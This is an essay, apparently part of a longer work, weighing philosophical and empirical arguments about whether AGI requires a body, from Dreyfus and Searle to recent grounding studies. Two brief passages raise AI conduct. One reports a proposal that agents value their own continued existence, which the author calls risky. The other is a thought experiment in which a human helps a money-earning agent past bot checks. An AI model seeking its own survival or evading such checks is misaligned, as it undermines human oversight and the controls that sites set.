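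Some people want much longer delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risks very small. If governments agreed to this, nearly every open forecast of AGI would fail, including his own group's, but those failures would not be evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

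However, the delays of 2026 came too late to explain the forecasts that have already failed. The last of their deadlines, Elon Musk's, passed in April 2026 even on the most generous reading. The government's withdrawal order came two months after that deadline, and Anthropic's postponement came seven months after it.

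## What it means to say that intelligence needs a body

The argument that intelligence needs a body applies only to systems confined to computers. It implies that they will fall short of human-level intelligence, or reach it late, even if the labs solve every other problem. Fixed weights, scarce chips and deliberate delay, by contrast, would hold back a robot as much as a chatbot. People who make the argument about bodies mean at least four different things by it, and not all of them would explain why forecasts have run late.

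### What counts as a body

Embodiment, in the ordinary sense, means having a physical body that senses and acts in the world. People and robot vacuum cleaners both have one. A language model runs on a physical server, but the server isn't a body in this sense because the model normally doesn't sense the server's surroundings or move anything in them.

Researchers often define embodiment to include more than physical bodies. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) includes agents that sense and move in a "physical or virtual environment". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) also allows simulated systems, provided they act autonomously, get feedback from their environment and keep an identity over time.

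The widest definition comes from Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, a call for embodied AI as the next step towards AGI. For them, anything that perceives its environment, influences it and learns from it has a body. One of their examples is a router that adapts to traffic on a telecommunications network. They exclude current language models, whose training is mostly static, but would include a personal assistant that kept learning from its user.

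If a router has a body, then a software agent that learned from its work would have one too, without anyone building a robot. This definition makes it easier to believe that intelligence needs a body, but it also means that a shortage of good robots can't explain a delay. Continual learning is most of what today's agents lack, and they could gain it without a physical body. The four claims are more distinctive and more interesting if "body" means a physical one.

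### Four different claims

The necessity claim is that no system without a body can have human-level general intelligence. If this is true, a system that runs only on servers will never have it, however much data and computing power it uses. Forecasts of the bodiless "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei describes would then be wrong about whether it can be built, as well as when.

The developmental claim is that a system must learn through a body, even if it could later think without one. Every child has to learn through its own body, but a lab would have to meet this requirement only once, because it could train one model through robots and then copy the weights to many servers that have no robots attached. The lab would still be unable to build AGI until the robots had gathered enough experience.

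According to the training-data claim, text lacks information about the physical world that general intelligence requires. On this view, the remedy is better data, such as video or recordings of people's movements, and the system never has to act. For example, training a model on a million hours of video of people tying knots might be enough, but a supporter of the developmental claim would say that the model still had to try tying one.

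Finally, the definitional claim is that "general intelligence" includes physical skill. Under this definition, a system on a server doesn't qualify, however well it thinks, because it can't do physical tasks such as cooking dinner. It would qualify if it were connected to a capable robot. No experiment could refute this claim, because it is about how to use a term. The claim also explains few of the lab leaders' missed forecasts, because most of their definitions exclude physical work.

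The claim that intelligence needs a body is easily confused with the claim that some tasks need one. The title of *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests the first claim, but the essay concedes that the answer depends on how AGI is defined. It requires AGI to be at least as good as a human "in every aspect". By this standard, a digital system that ran a laboratory and invented breakthrough technologies would not be AGI, because it couldn't do the work of farming or construction. The essay itself calls it a "tautology" that bodily tasks need a body.

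Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, combines two of the claims in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He first makes the definitional claim that a complete definition of AGI must include the ability to solve physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. He then argues that text can't teach a system to do this, and contrasts the physical world with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of legal Othello moves and found that they could work out the board position from the network's internal states. Spiegel points out that the moves in Othello fully determine the board, which is why people can play it with pen and paper. He sees no reason to think that a verbal description determines the state of the physical world in the same way.

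Spiegel is surely right that text leaves a lot out. His argument depends on whether general intelligence requires what is missing, and he settles that mostly by how he defines general intelligence. He expects that adding images and recorded actions will also fail in the near term, partly because nobody has enough data from bodies in action. The shortage could seriously hinder building a good robot without hindering a system that only has to think.

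Tan and Jaiswal argue that any explanation of why a banana of a certain shade is safe to eat must eventually rest on people having eaten similar ones, so the explanation is "rooted in embodiment". But someone who has never eaten a banana can still know that it is safe, just as most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous have never eaten one.

They also expect that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced by an AI until it has successfully controlled a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for a long time. This prediction about researchers has not held up especially well so far. When Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel explained in 2026 why today's models fell short of what they were looking for, neither complained about the lack of a body.

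### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Dreyfus makes the most detailed argument for the necessity claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which developed a 1967 paper. He begins with perception, arguing that people recognise things by expecting a whole, and that the expectation changes how the details look. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who sips milk expecting water at first tastes neither milk nor water.

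Dreyfus's second premise is that a digital computer can't work this way, because it has to start with definite details and combine them by rules. The right rule depends on the context, and the computer needs another rule to recognise the context. A program that processes the word "knife" must work out whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. AI researchers tried to solve this by storing typical situations as "frames". Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to select the right one, and so on without end.

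Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress through bodily skill. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over and copes with situations the rules don't cover. A blind man exploring with a cane notices the objects its tip touches, not the changing pressure on his palm. A skilled person can feel whether things are going well without checking a list of features. Dreyfus concluded that pattern recognition is a bodily skill and that all intelligent behaviour depends on it. AI would therefore be possible only if someone could build an artificial agent with a body.

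The second premise described the programs of 1972 well, but not neural networks. In a language model, the internal representation of each word depends on the words around it. The model treats "knife" differently in a recipe and in a crime report without first looking up a rule for distinguishing the two. Dreyfus's main example is now evidence against his argument too. He wrote that no one knew how to begin building a versatile machine for taking dictation and that further progress was unlikely. Software on servers now transcribes the speech of strangers. The fact that it learned from recordings of people who had bodies would support only the training-data claim.

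He also argued that a digital machine can't have vague expectations because it only passes through "a series of determinate states". This argument is weak by his own standards. He warned psychologists not to confuse the physical processes in a brain with what the person perceives, and the same distinction applies to computers. A chip's states are exact, but a network running on the chip can give the next word a 60% chance of being "milk" and change that estimate a moment later.

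The part of Dreyfus's argument that has lasted best concerns relevance. *What Computers Can't Do* argues that facts matter to people because of their tasks, which serve goals that come from bodily and social needs. Dreyfus thought that giving a machine goals directly, as a utility function that assigns a value to each possible outcome, would fail for two reasons. A program would have to check its list of objectives at set intervals, whereas people's concerns constantly affect what they notice. People also often discover what they need only when they get it. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he did not need before.

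The psychologist N. S. Sutherland, whom Dreyfus quotes, took the opposite view. He called drives such as hunger and thirst "parochial", because one could imagine a system that behaved intelligently without them.

Sutherland seems closer to the truth about most desk work. Training by reward changes a model's weights rather than giving it a list of objectives to consult, so what earned a reward in training affects every later step. That is much closer to how Dreyfus describes human concerns. Hunger also doesn't seem to help anyone choose the next step of a proof. AI has now proved major theorems, which required picking promising steps out of a vast number of useless ones.

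Dreyfus's point about discovering needs is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities, and when models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful. If Dreyfus is right, we would expect roughly this weakness in deciding what is worth doing. But we would also expect it if models simply lacked feedback on such work, and they have been getting better at hard-to-score tasks without acquiring any bodily needs.

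Critics of Hubert Dreyfus mostly remembered a weaker argument of his, that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert mocked it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus repeated in 1972 that the outlook was "not very promising", because the machine would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. His objection was that computers were too slow, and robots have since learned to play.

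Dreyfus thought that digital computers could never, in principle, fully achieve AI. But he allowed that someone could build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like a human's. According to the published summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), such an agent would need a body and a society "more or less like ours". This condition demands much more than sensors and wheels, and today's robots would not meet it either.

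### Brooks on building from the bottom up

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, reached a similar conclusion through engineering. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he has devoted much of his career to the idea that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) called this the physical grounding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent system must connect its representations to the world through sensors and actuators, and typed input and output don't count as such a connection.

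In Brooks's robot Allen, for example, the first layer of control treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle. A second layer made it wander off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made it look for distant places and head towards them. Each new layer relied on the ones below it. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often instead of storing a description.

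Brooks supported the hypothesis with an argument from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life began about 3.5 billion years ago, humans appeared 2.5 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence because they took most of that time to evolve, and that language and reason are "rather simple" once a creature can move and sense.

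He raised the best objection himself: progress may have sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. That is a fair reply about robots, but it doesn't show that a system without sensors can't reason.

Engineers have since taken the shortcut that Brooks rejected, building language models that could use language and solve hard problems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. His dates and his account of evolution could still be right, because evolution had to produce an animal that could talk before any text existed, while engineers could train models on text people had already written. Brooks has also granted that nobody knows whether the human design is necessary for intelligence, though it is clearly sufficient.

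In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argued that those environments need not be physical. He proposed using operating systems and databases instead. His group's software robot, or "softbot", had to plan with incomplete information and carry out parts of its plan before the rest was ready. Today's agents work in much the same way. Etzioni thought physical robots would distract researchers with difficult but peripheral problems of perception and movement, which Brooks considered central.

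### Minds and living bodies

*The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, introduced enactivism, the view that cognition is something a whole organism does as it deals with its surroundings. On this view, the brain does not simply build an inner copy of a world that is already there.

Later enactivists, including Thompson, tied cognition closely to being alive. In outline, they argue that a living thing has to keep itself going, so some things are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium that can feed on it. Cognition, in their view, is dealing with the world in light of what is good or bad for oneself. On this view, a system that doesn't have to keep itself going has no cognition of its own, however useful its output is to people.

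The enactivist argument is weak as an objection to AGI forecasts because of how it defines cognition. By that definition, a language model can prove a theorem without engaging in cognition. Lab leaders have forecast what AI will be able to do, and a system could do all of it without cognition in this sense.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the more general objection that their opponents confuse what causes cognition with what it consists of. A mathematician may depend on a pencil to work out a long sum, but the pencil doesn't do any of the thinking. They aimed this objection mainly at philosophers who count notebooks and other tools as parts of the mind, but it also applies to bodies. The fact that hands and eyes affect how people think doesn't mean that thinking partly consists of what hands and eyes do.

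The distinction matters for AI because one cause can often replace another. If a body only supplies useful signals, then perhaps cameras, recordings or a simulation could supply them instead, but if it is part of what thinking is, nothing could replace it. The objection therefore weakens the necessity claim but does not affect the developmental and training-data claims, since both are about causes.

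The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio focuses more on the inside of the body than on hands and eyes. He has long argued that feelings tell the brain how well the body is doing, and that people make bad decisions without them. In April 2026 he and four colleagues applied this idea to AI in the journal *Neuron*. They reason that an animal survives only by keeping its internal state stable, which gives it a reason to be careful (McNulty, 2026, *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*). "Today's AI systems have no built-in costs or disincentives," said Akila Kadambi, the lead author. She and her colleagues think that an AI with a similar reason to be careful would ask for more information when it was unsure instead of making a confident wrong guess.

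Kadambi overstates the contrast, since developers already penalise wrong answers during training. More importantly, her group wants engineers to simulate what internal states do for people, such as registering uncertainty and weighing the use of resources, and doesn't think AI has to copy human biology. A program on a server could simulate these functions, so the proposal is compatible with AGI that has no physical body.

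Paolo and colleagues have a similar idea, which they call "care". They want agents to value their own continued existence and their ties to people, and to learn the value of truth as a result. Giving a powerful system a strong interest in its own survival has obvious risks, and it is unclear why a system would need that interest to check its facts.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also links the mind to the regulation of a living body, but his main subject is consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. He thinks conscious experience is rooted in how the brain constantly predicts and controls the body's condition. If he is right, an AI without a living body might never feel anything but could still meet every definition of AGI that the lab leaders have used.

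### The argument from known intelligences

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. Their evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of humans is evolutionarily continuous with that of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees.

Every known general intelligence has a body, but each also has parents, breathes oxygen and needs sleep, and few people think AGI will need any of those three. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, a sample of one. He proposes counting something as a requirement only if a system without it would fail at a substantial range of tasks. Under this test, people who claim that intelligence needs a body have to name those tasks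 and show why a system without a body would fail at them.

The sample is also biased in a way that adding more animals can't fix. Evolution works only on things that survive and reproduce, so it could never have produced an intelligence without a body, even if one were possible. Every animal we consider intelligent would therefore have a body whether or not intelligence requires one, so the fact that they all do is not evidence for either side.

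The hypothesis is also weaker than it looks, because Fellous and colleagues allow the body to be simulated. They add that embodiment may be how to get from "simulated general intelligence", which language models may already show, to the "actual" kind. They don't make clear what actual general intelligence could do that the simulated kind could not.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) say they think symphonies and complex scientific theories require embodiment and self-awareness as well as language, invention and complex inference. They attribute chatbots' limits to an apparent lack of embodiment and self-awareness. AI has since done very complex inference without a body. It is still unclear whether it can also produce a great scientific theory, which is the ability Demis Hassabis is waiting for.

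### A vat, a paralysed person and a network

Three cases help separate the claims. The first is a brain that once had an ordinary body but now floats in a vat, where a computer sends it the signals its body would have sent. The second is a healthy adult who becomes completely paralysed but stays conscious. The third is a software agent that exists permanently in a computer network.

| Claim | Brain in a vat | Paralysed adult | Network agent |
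|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ruled out, unless a simulated body counts | Can be generally intelligent, since the body is still alive | Ruled out, unless a software body counts |
| Developmental | Can be, since it learned through a body | Can be, for the same reason | Only if its training included a body |
| Training-data | Can be | Can be | Depends on its data |
| Definitional | Ruled out | Ruled out, if taken literally | Ruled out until it can control a capable robot |

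Dreyfus thought that a "brain in a bottle" might be unable to respond to new kinds of situations, because it could not engage in practical activity. But if the signals the brain received were perfect, it is hard to see what would stop it from solving an equation. Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli reply that the vat holding the brain would have to regulate its chemistry and respond to everything it did, which would make the vat a substitute body. That is plausible, but part of this body is a computer simulation, and anyone who accepts a partly simulated body has little reason to insist that an AI's body must be physical.

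A variation separates the developmental claim from the training-data claim. Imagine a brain that has been in the vat from the start and receives a recording of someone else's experience. It gets all the information that a normal person would, but its own decisions change nothing. The nearest real experiment is one from 1963, cited by Paolo and colleagues. A kitten that moved around by itself developed normal vision, while one that saw the same things passively did not. The result favours the developmental claim, at least for vision in kittens.

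The case of a paralysed adult counts against the view that intelligence requires continuous physical action. A chess player who becomes paralysed does not forget how to play. But the case is compatible with most of the other views. The player still has a living body that needs food and keeps its temperature steady, which is enough on Damasio's view. The player also spent years learning through movement, so someone paralysed from birth would be a better test of the developmental claim.

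Paralysis is a bigger problem for the definitional claim. If general intelligence includes the ability to repair a car, the player lost general intelligence in the accident, and hardly anyone would describe it that way. One could answer that the player still knows how to repair a car and lacks only the means. But a system on a server might know how too, so the question is again whether it has the right knowledge, which is what the training-data claim is about.

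Suppose the network agent runs for years, finds and repairs faults, and remembers what worked. Suppose it also pays for its computing from its earnings, so a run of bad decisions would shut it down. Etzioni would say that it acts in a real environment, and by Paolo and colleagues' definition it has a body. Its budget resembles the internal state that Kadambi and colleagues want engineers to simulate. Dreyfus would probably object that the budget is just another objective that a programmer chose.

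Brooks would reject the agent because it has no physical sensors or actuators, but these would be easy to add. If it could read the temperature of its own servers and adjust the fans, it would technically meet his requirement, but nobody would expect this to make it better at designing experiments. Anyone who says intelligence needs a body therefore has to explain what a human body contributes to thinking that control of the fans would not. The most plausible answers are rich feedback from the world and having something to lose, and engineers could try to provide both in software.

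## Whether words can have meaning for a system that has never sensed the world

A body might give words their meaning, which would be a more basic contribution to thinking than feedback or having something to lose. A child learns the word "hot" partly by touching hot things, whereas a language model trained only on text learns it only from its use among other words. The model's words might therefore mean nothing to it even when its answers are perfect, or its answers might go wrong whenever a task depends on what the words stand for. Only the wrong answers could explain why forecasts have run late, because the forecasts are about what AI can do.

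### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word is defined by other Chinese words, which we would also have to look up, so we could go on forever without learning what any of them meant. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on what they knew about the world. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language could not, even if given everything ever written in Chinese.

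Harnad was writing about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols according to their shape. People can interpret the symbols, but the meaning is in their heads, as it is when they read a book. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how the symbols could have meaning within the system itself. "Grounding" generally means whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it stands for.

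Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A system first forms copies of the shapes that horses cast on its eyes and uses them to judge how similar two views are. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Harnad thought neural networks would be good at this step. Once the system has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees.

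On this account, only the basic words need sensory experience. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) estimates how many there are by treating a dictionary as a network in which words point to the words they help define. About a tenth of the words were enough to define all the rest, and the smallest sufficient sets were about half that size. So even if Harnad is right, people could learn most of their vocabulary from language alone.

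In a footnote to his paper, Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling minds, "not for AI in general". If a machine could do everything its designers wanted with ungrounded symbols, the designers would have no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to it. But Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. That suspicion is the part relevant to forecasts, and experiments can test it.

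### The man in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had made a related argument ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

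Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching characters by shape. People pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The characters coming in are questions, though he doesn't know it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

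The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a response from the philosopher Jack Copeland. Parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the person catching it may have no idea how to solve them. In the same way, something inside Searle might understand Chinese even if he didn't. This doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese, but it does show that Searle's own lack of understanding doesn't rule it out.

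Other critics accepted that a computer shut in a room can't understand language but said that one inside a robot could. With a camera and arms, it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle rejected this robot reply. He imagined that some of the characters reaching him in the room came from the robot's camera, and that some of those he sent out moved its legs. He wouldn't know this, and would only have more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the program and the world, and that the failure of this link doesn't show that every link would fail. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

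Searle's Chinese room argument gives little support to the view that language models need bodies. If it is sound for a program on a server, it is equally sound for the same program in a robot. The argument also doesn't predict that AI will fail at anything, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are flawless.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. In their version, as retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, using the patterns it has learned.

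Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted that the impostor would give itself away. They thought the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never perceived the objects involved. Their argument is more useful than Searle's because it could turn out to be wrong. For language models, the specific prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and models have improved greatly since.

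A defender of the argument could say that the octopus has overheard only two people's messages, while a language model has read trillions of words, including physics textbooks and probably instructions for building catapults. That is a good reason to expect the octopus to do worse, but it attributes the failure to the amount and variety of text rather than to the lack of contact with coconuts. A defender could also say that a model's answers are meaningless however good they are. That may be true, but it has no more bearing on what AI can do than the Chinese room has.

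### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

All these arguments make it seem that thinking depends on sensing. The philosopher David Chalmers argues against this view in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He reconstructs the case against language models from two premises, that they have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He mainly disputes the second. The version he considers requires only that a thinker has been able to sense at some time, so a person who lost every sense could still think.

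Chalmers defines a "pure thinker" as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, the floating man, who comes into existence in mid-air and sees and feels nothing, but is certain that he exists.

Chalmers argues that we can imagine, without any obvious contradiction, a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can imagine in this way is possible unless someone gives a specific reason why it isn't. One of several candidate reasons he examines is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He thinks theories that tie thought to the body or to action may likewise hold for some thoughts, but that nobody has made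 a convincing case that they hold for all.

A pure thinker, one that has never sensed the world, would have a peculiar, abstract mind. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, and could entertain a scientific theory as a set of quantities related by laws. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "dancing". Without language, it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, because nothing would connect it to them. If it could read that Obama came from Hawaii and became president, it could use his name to think about him, as we do with historical figures we know only from books. Text would still not give it a full grasp of red.

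The argument is weakest where it moves from what we can imagine to what is possible, and moving to what a lab could build is a larger step still. Chalmers thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think, and he doesn't claim that language models think. But at least for mathematics, the mere absence of sensation doesn't seem enough to support the claim that sensing is necessary.

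### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate into five uses. The last column of the table below combines their view with points that others dispute.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example | Can a text-only model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing itself | "Paris" and the city | Yes, they argue, particularly after training on human feedback |
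| Sensorimotor | A word and stored perceptions or movements | "Football" and the movement of kicking | Not from text alone |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" | Yes |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a remark | Asking someone to rephrase | Disputed; Bender and Koller think not |
| Epistemic | A word and stored facts | A medical program looking up a disease | Yes |

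Harnad's solution was sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it only connects one representation to another inside the same system. A stored picture of a horse doesn't refer to horses by itself, so we still have to explain what connects the picture to the animal. Harnad would fairly reply that horses caused the picture. But if that causal connection is what makes the picture refer to horses, it is no longer obvious that the connection has to run through a camera or an eye.

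A text-only model is connected to the world through people. They visit Paris and write about it, and their writing shapes the model's internal states. To the extent that people then reward true answers during training, the states that help produce those answers acquire the function of tracking the facts. Similarly, a fuel gauge is about fuel because it is connected to the tank and its function is to track the fuel. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can have referential grounding without images or a body, though they do not say that such a model understands anything. They also conclude that having images or a body would not guarantee referential grounding.

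One objection is that the model's words are connected to the world only through other people's experience. People also use some words this way, since few of those who talk about quarks have ever detected one. But a person who learns the word "quark" already has words such as "small" that rest on their own experience. Philosophers have not settled whether all of a system's words could depend on the experience of others and still have meaning.

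An agent doesn't have to borrow all of its meaning, however. When it deletes a file and the next command fails because the file is gone, its word "file" is connected to a real thing it has just changed. Bakshi remarks that a system whose symbols are not connected to the shared world could not be a witness. An agent that was monitoring a server during a crash could at least report what it had observed, which the octopus could not do for coconuts.

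### Ma and Narayanan's argument

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a system can be intelligent without embodiment, by which they mean spatial presence in the physical world. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience, four properties they drew from five established definitions of intelligence. They argue that an agent on a computer could have all four.

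To be motivated, an agent has to rank some situations above others. Symbols come with no ranking, so the agent must get one from elsewhere. Antonio Damasio and others think the ranking comes from the need to keep a body alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a very difficult long-term goal, and that a sufficiently difficult goal in a digital environment could also provide a ranking.

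They think prediction is the only property that needs no grounding, because language models learned to predict text from its statistics. To understand causes, an agent must also act, see what changes and revise its expectations, which it can do in any environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it also needs grounding to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and a method of finding actions that lead to the good ones. Programs without bodies have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way.

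The title's claim that intelligence doesn't require a body is better supported than its claim that intelligence requires grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system without a body can have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. It doesn't follow that intelligence requires grounding, because a system might be intelligent in some other way. Ma and Narayanan address this by pointing out that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the choice of definitions. Only the claim about bodies matters for explaining late forecasts.

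That half also depends heavily on a definition. Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, but they define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent on the internet can do without physical intuition. Supporters of the definitional claim would reject that definition. The four properties are also too easy to acquire. A chess program that learns by playing against itself seems to have all four, since it has a goal, predicts the results of its moves, sees their effects and improves with practice, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument is therefore good evidence that some intelligence needs no body, but much weaker evidence about intelligence as broad as a person's.

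The term "grounding" can also be stretched to cover too much. Ma and Narayanan say that a reward must be grounded in "real-world utility", but their examples of successful learning include chess and Go, where winning has no obvious use. If a game score counts as grounding, almost every trained agent is grounded, and we learn very little from the claim that intelligence requires grounding.

In one thought experiment, an agent has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, writes small programs that customers pay to use, and does more of whatever earns the most. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past checks for bots, but contributes no ideas. The helper does very little of the work, and none of it teaches the agent what its words mean, even if one could say that the agent has borrowed the helper's body.

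Ma and Narayanan also conceded that AI would probably "arise *first* from embodiment", because it is hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world. Developments in the following months did not match this prediction, and robots still lag well behind systems that work only on computers.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

We can't work out from these arguments how much a model misses by learning from text, but Qihui Xu and colleagues measured it in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They took 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated in two earlier surveys. Some ratings were for qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Others were for how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and how much they use each of five parts of the body, such as the hands and feet. Xu and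 colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate the same words.

The models' ratings matched people's most closely for qualities that had little to do with the senses, less closely for sensory qualities, and least closely for movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision. We would expect these results if text leaves out part of what people learn through their senses and images supply some of it.

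The result supports a modest version of the training-data claim. However, the models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and they had to report how people experience things, not solve problems about them. A model could misjudge how much people use their feet in experiencing a ladder and still give sound advice on climbing one.

A more direct test is whether images help models with problems stated in words. In 2023, OpenAI gave the same exams to two versions of GPT-4, only one of which could take in images. Both scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the law school admission test, the version that could take in images scored 163 and the other scored 161. Chalmers calls the benefit of images surprisingly small, and suggests that the pictures may have contained facts missing from the text. If so, a written description of the same facts should help about as much.

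Yulu Qin and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), testing text-only models against versions of the same models that had been trained further on images. Both answered purely verbal questions that required knowing which categories things belong to, for example that a cat is an animal. The image-trained models often did better, but the two kinds of model hardly differed when the researchers tested their knowledge of the categories separately. The extra training seems to have helped the models apply what they already knew.

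Researchers have also looked for sensory structure in models trained only on text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how such models represent colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Colours that look alike to people tended to have similar representations in the models, although the match was better for warm colours than cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples that linked words to colour codes or to positions on a small grid. The largest model could then handle some words missing from the examples. After learning what "left" meant on the grid, for instance, it could often work out "right".

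Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar for geography, in work that Ma and Narayanan cite. They entered the names of tens of thousands of places into Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, and recorded the list of numbers *h* that represented each name inside the network. They then looked for a simple formula, *Wh* + *b*, that would turn those numbers into a latitude and longitude. They fitted *W* and *b* on some of the places and tested the formula on the others. The usual score for such a test is

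R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The largest model scored about 0.9, so its internal states contained a fairly good map of the world.

This weakens Benjamin Spiegel's objection to the earlier Othello finding. He argued that a network could reconstruct the board only because the moves fully determine it. Travel writing and news reports don't follow rules that determine where Lagos is, but together they contain enough clues to locate it. This also counts against Harnad's belief that a whole literature would be no more help than a dictionary, at least if the learner only has to recover how things are arranged. He could still say that nothing makes the map a map of the Earth, which is the problem that referential grounding addresses.

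A good score shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The evidence from Othello is stronger on this point because the researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

### What someone can work out without seeing red

Philosophers often discuss an imaginary scientist called Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Chalmers asks whether this would let her answer any question she couldn't answer before. For an ordinary person it might, because experience can make a hard question easy. If Mary reasoned perfectly, he thinks, it might only help her answer faster. People blind from birth are a real, less extreme case, and they know a good deal about colour.

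A system can therefore lack part of a concept without reaching worse conclusions, unless the answer depends on something that its training data doesn't contain and that it can't work out from the rest. For example, people rarely write down how hard one can squeeze a full paper cup before it spills. Ma and Narayanan accept that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire such physical intuition, although they also cite systems that have learned something about gravity from video. The gap could also affect some desk work, such as designing a comfortable handle.

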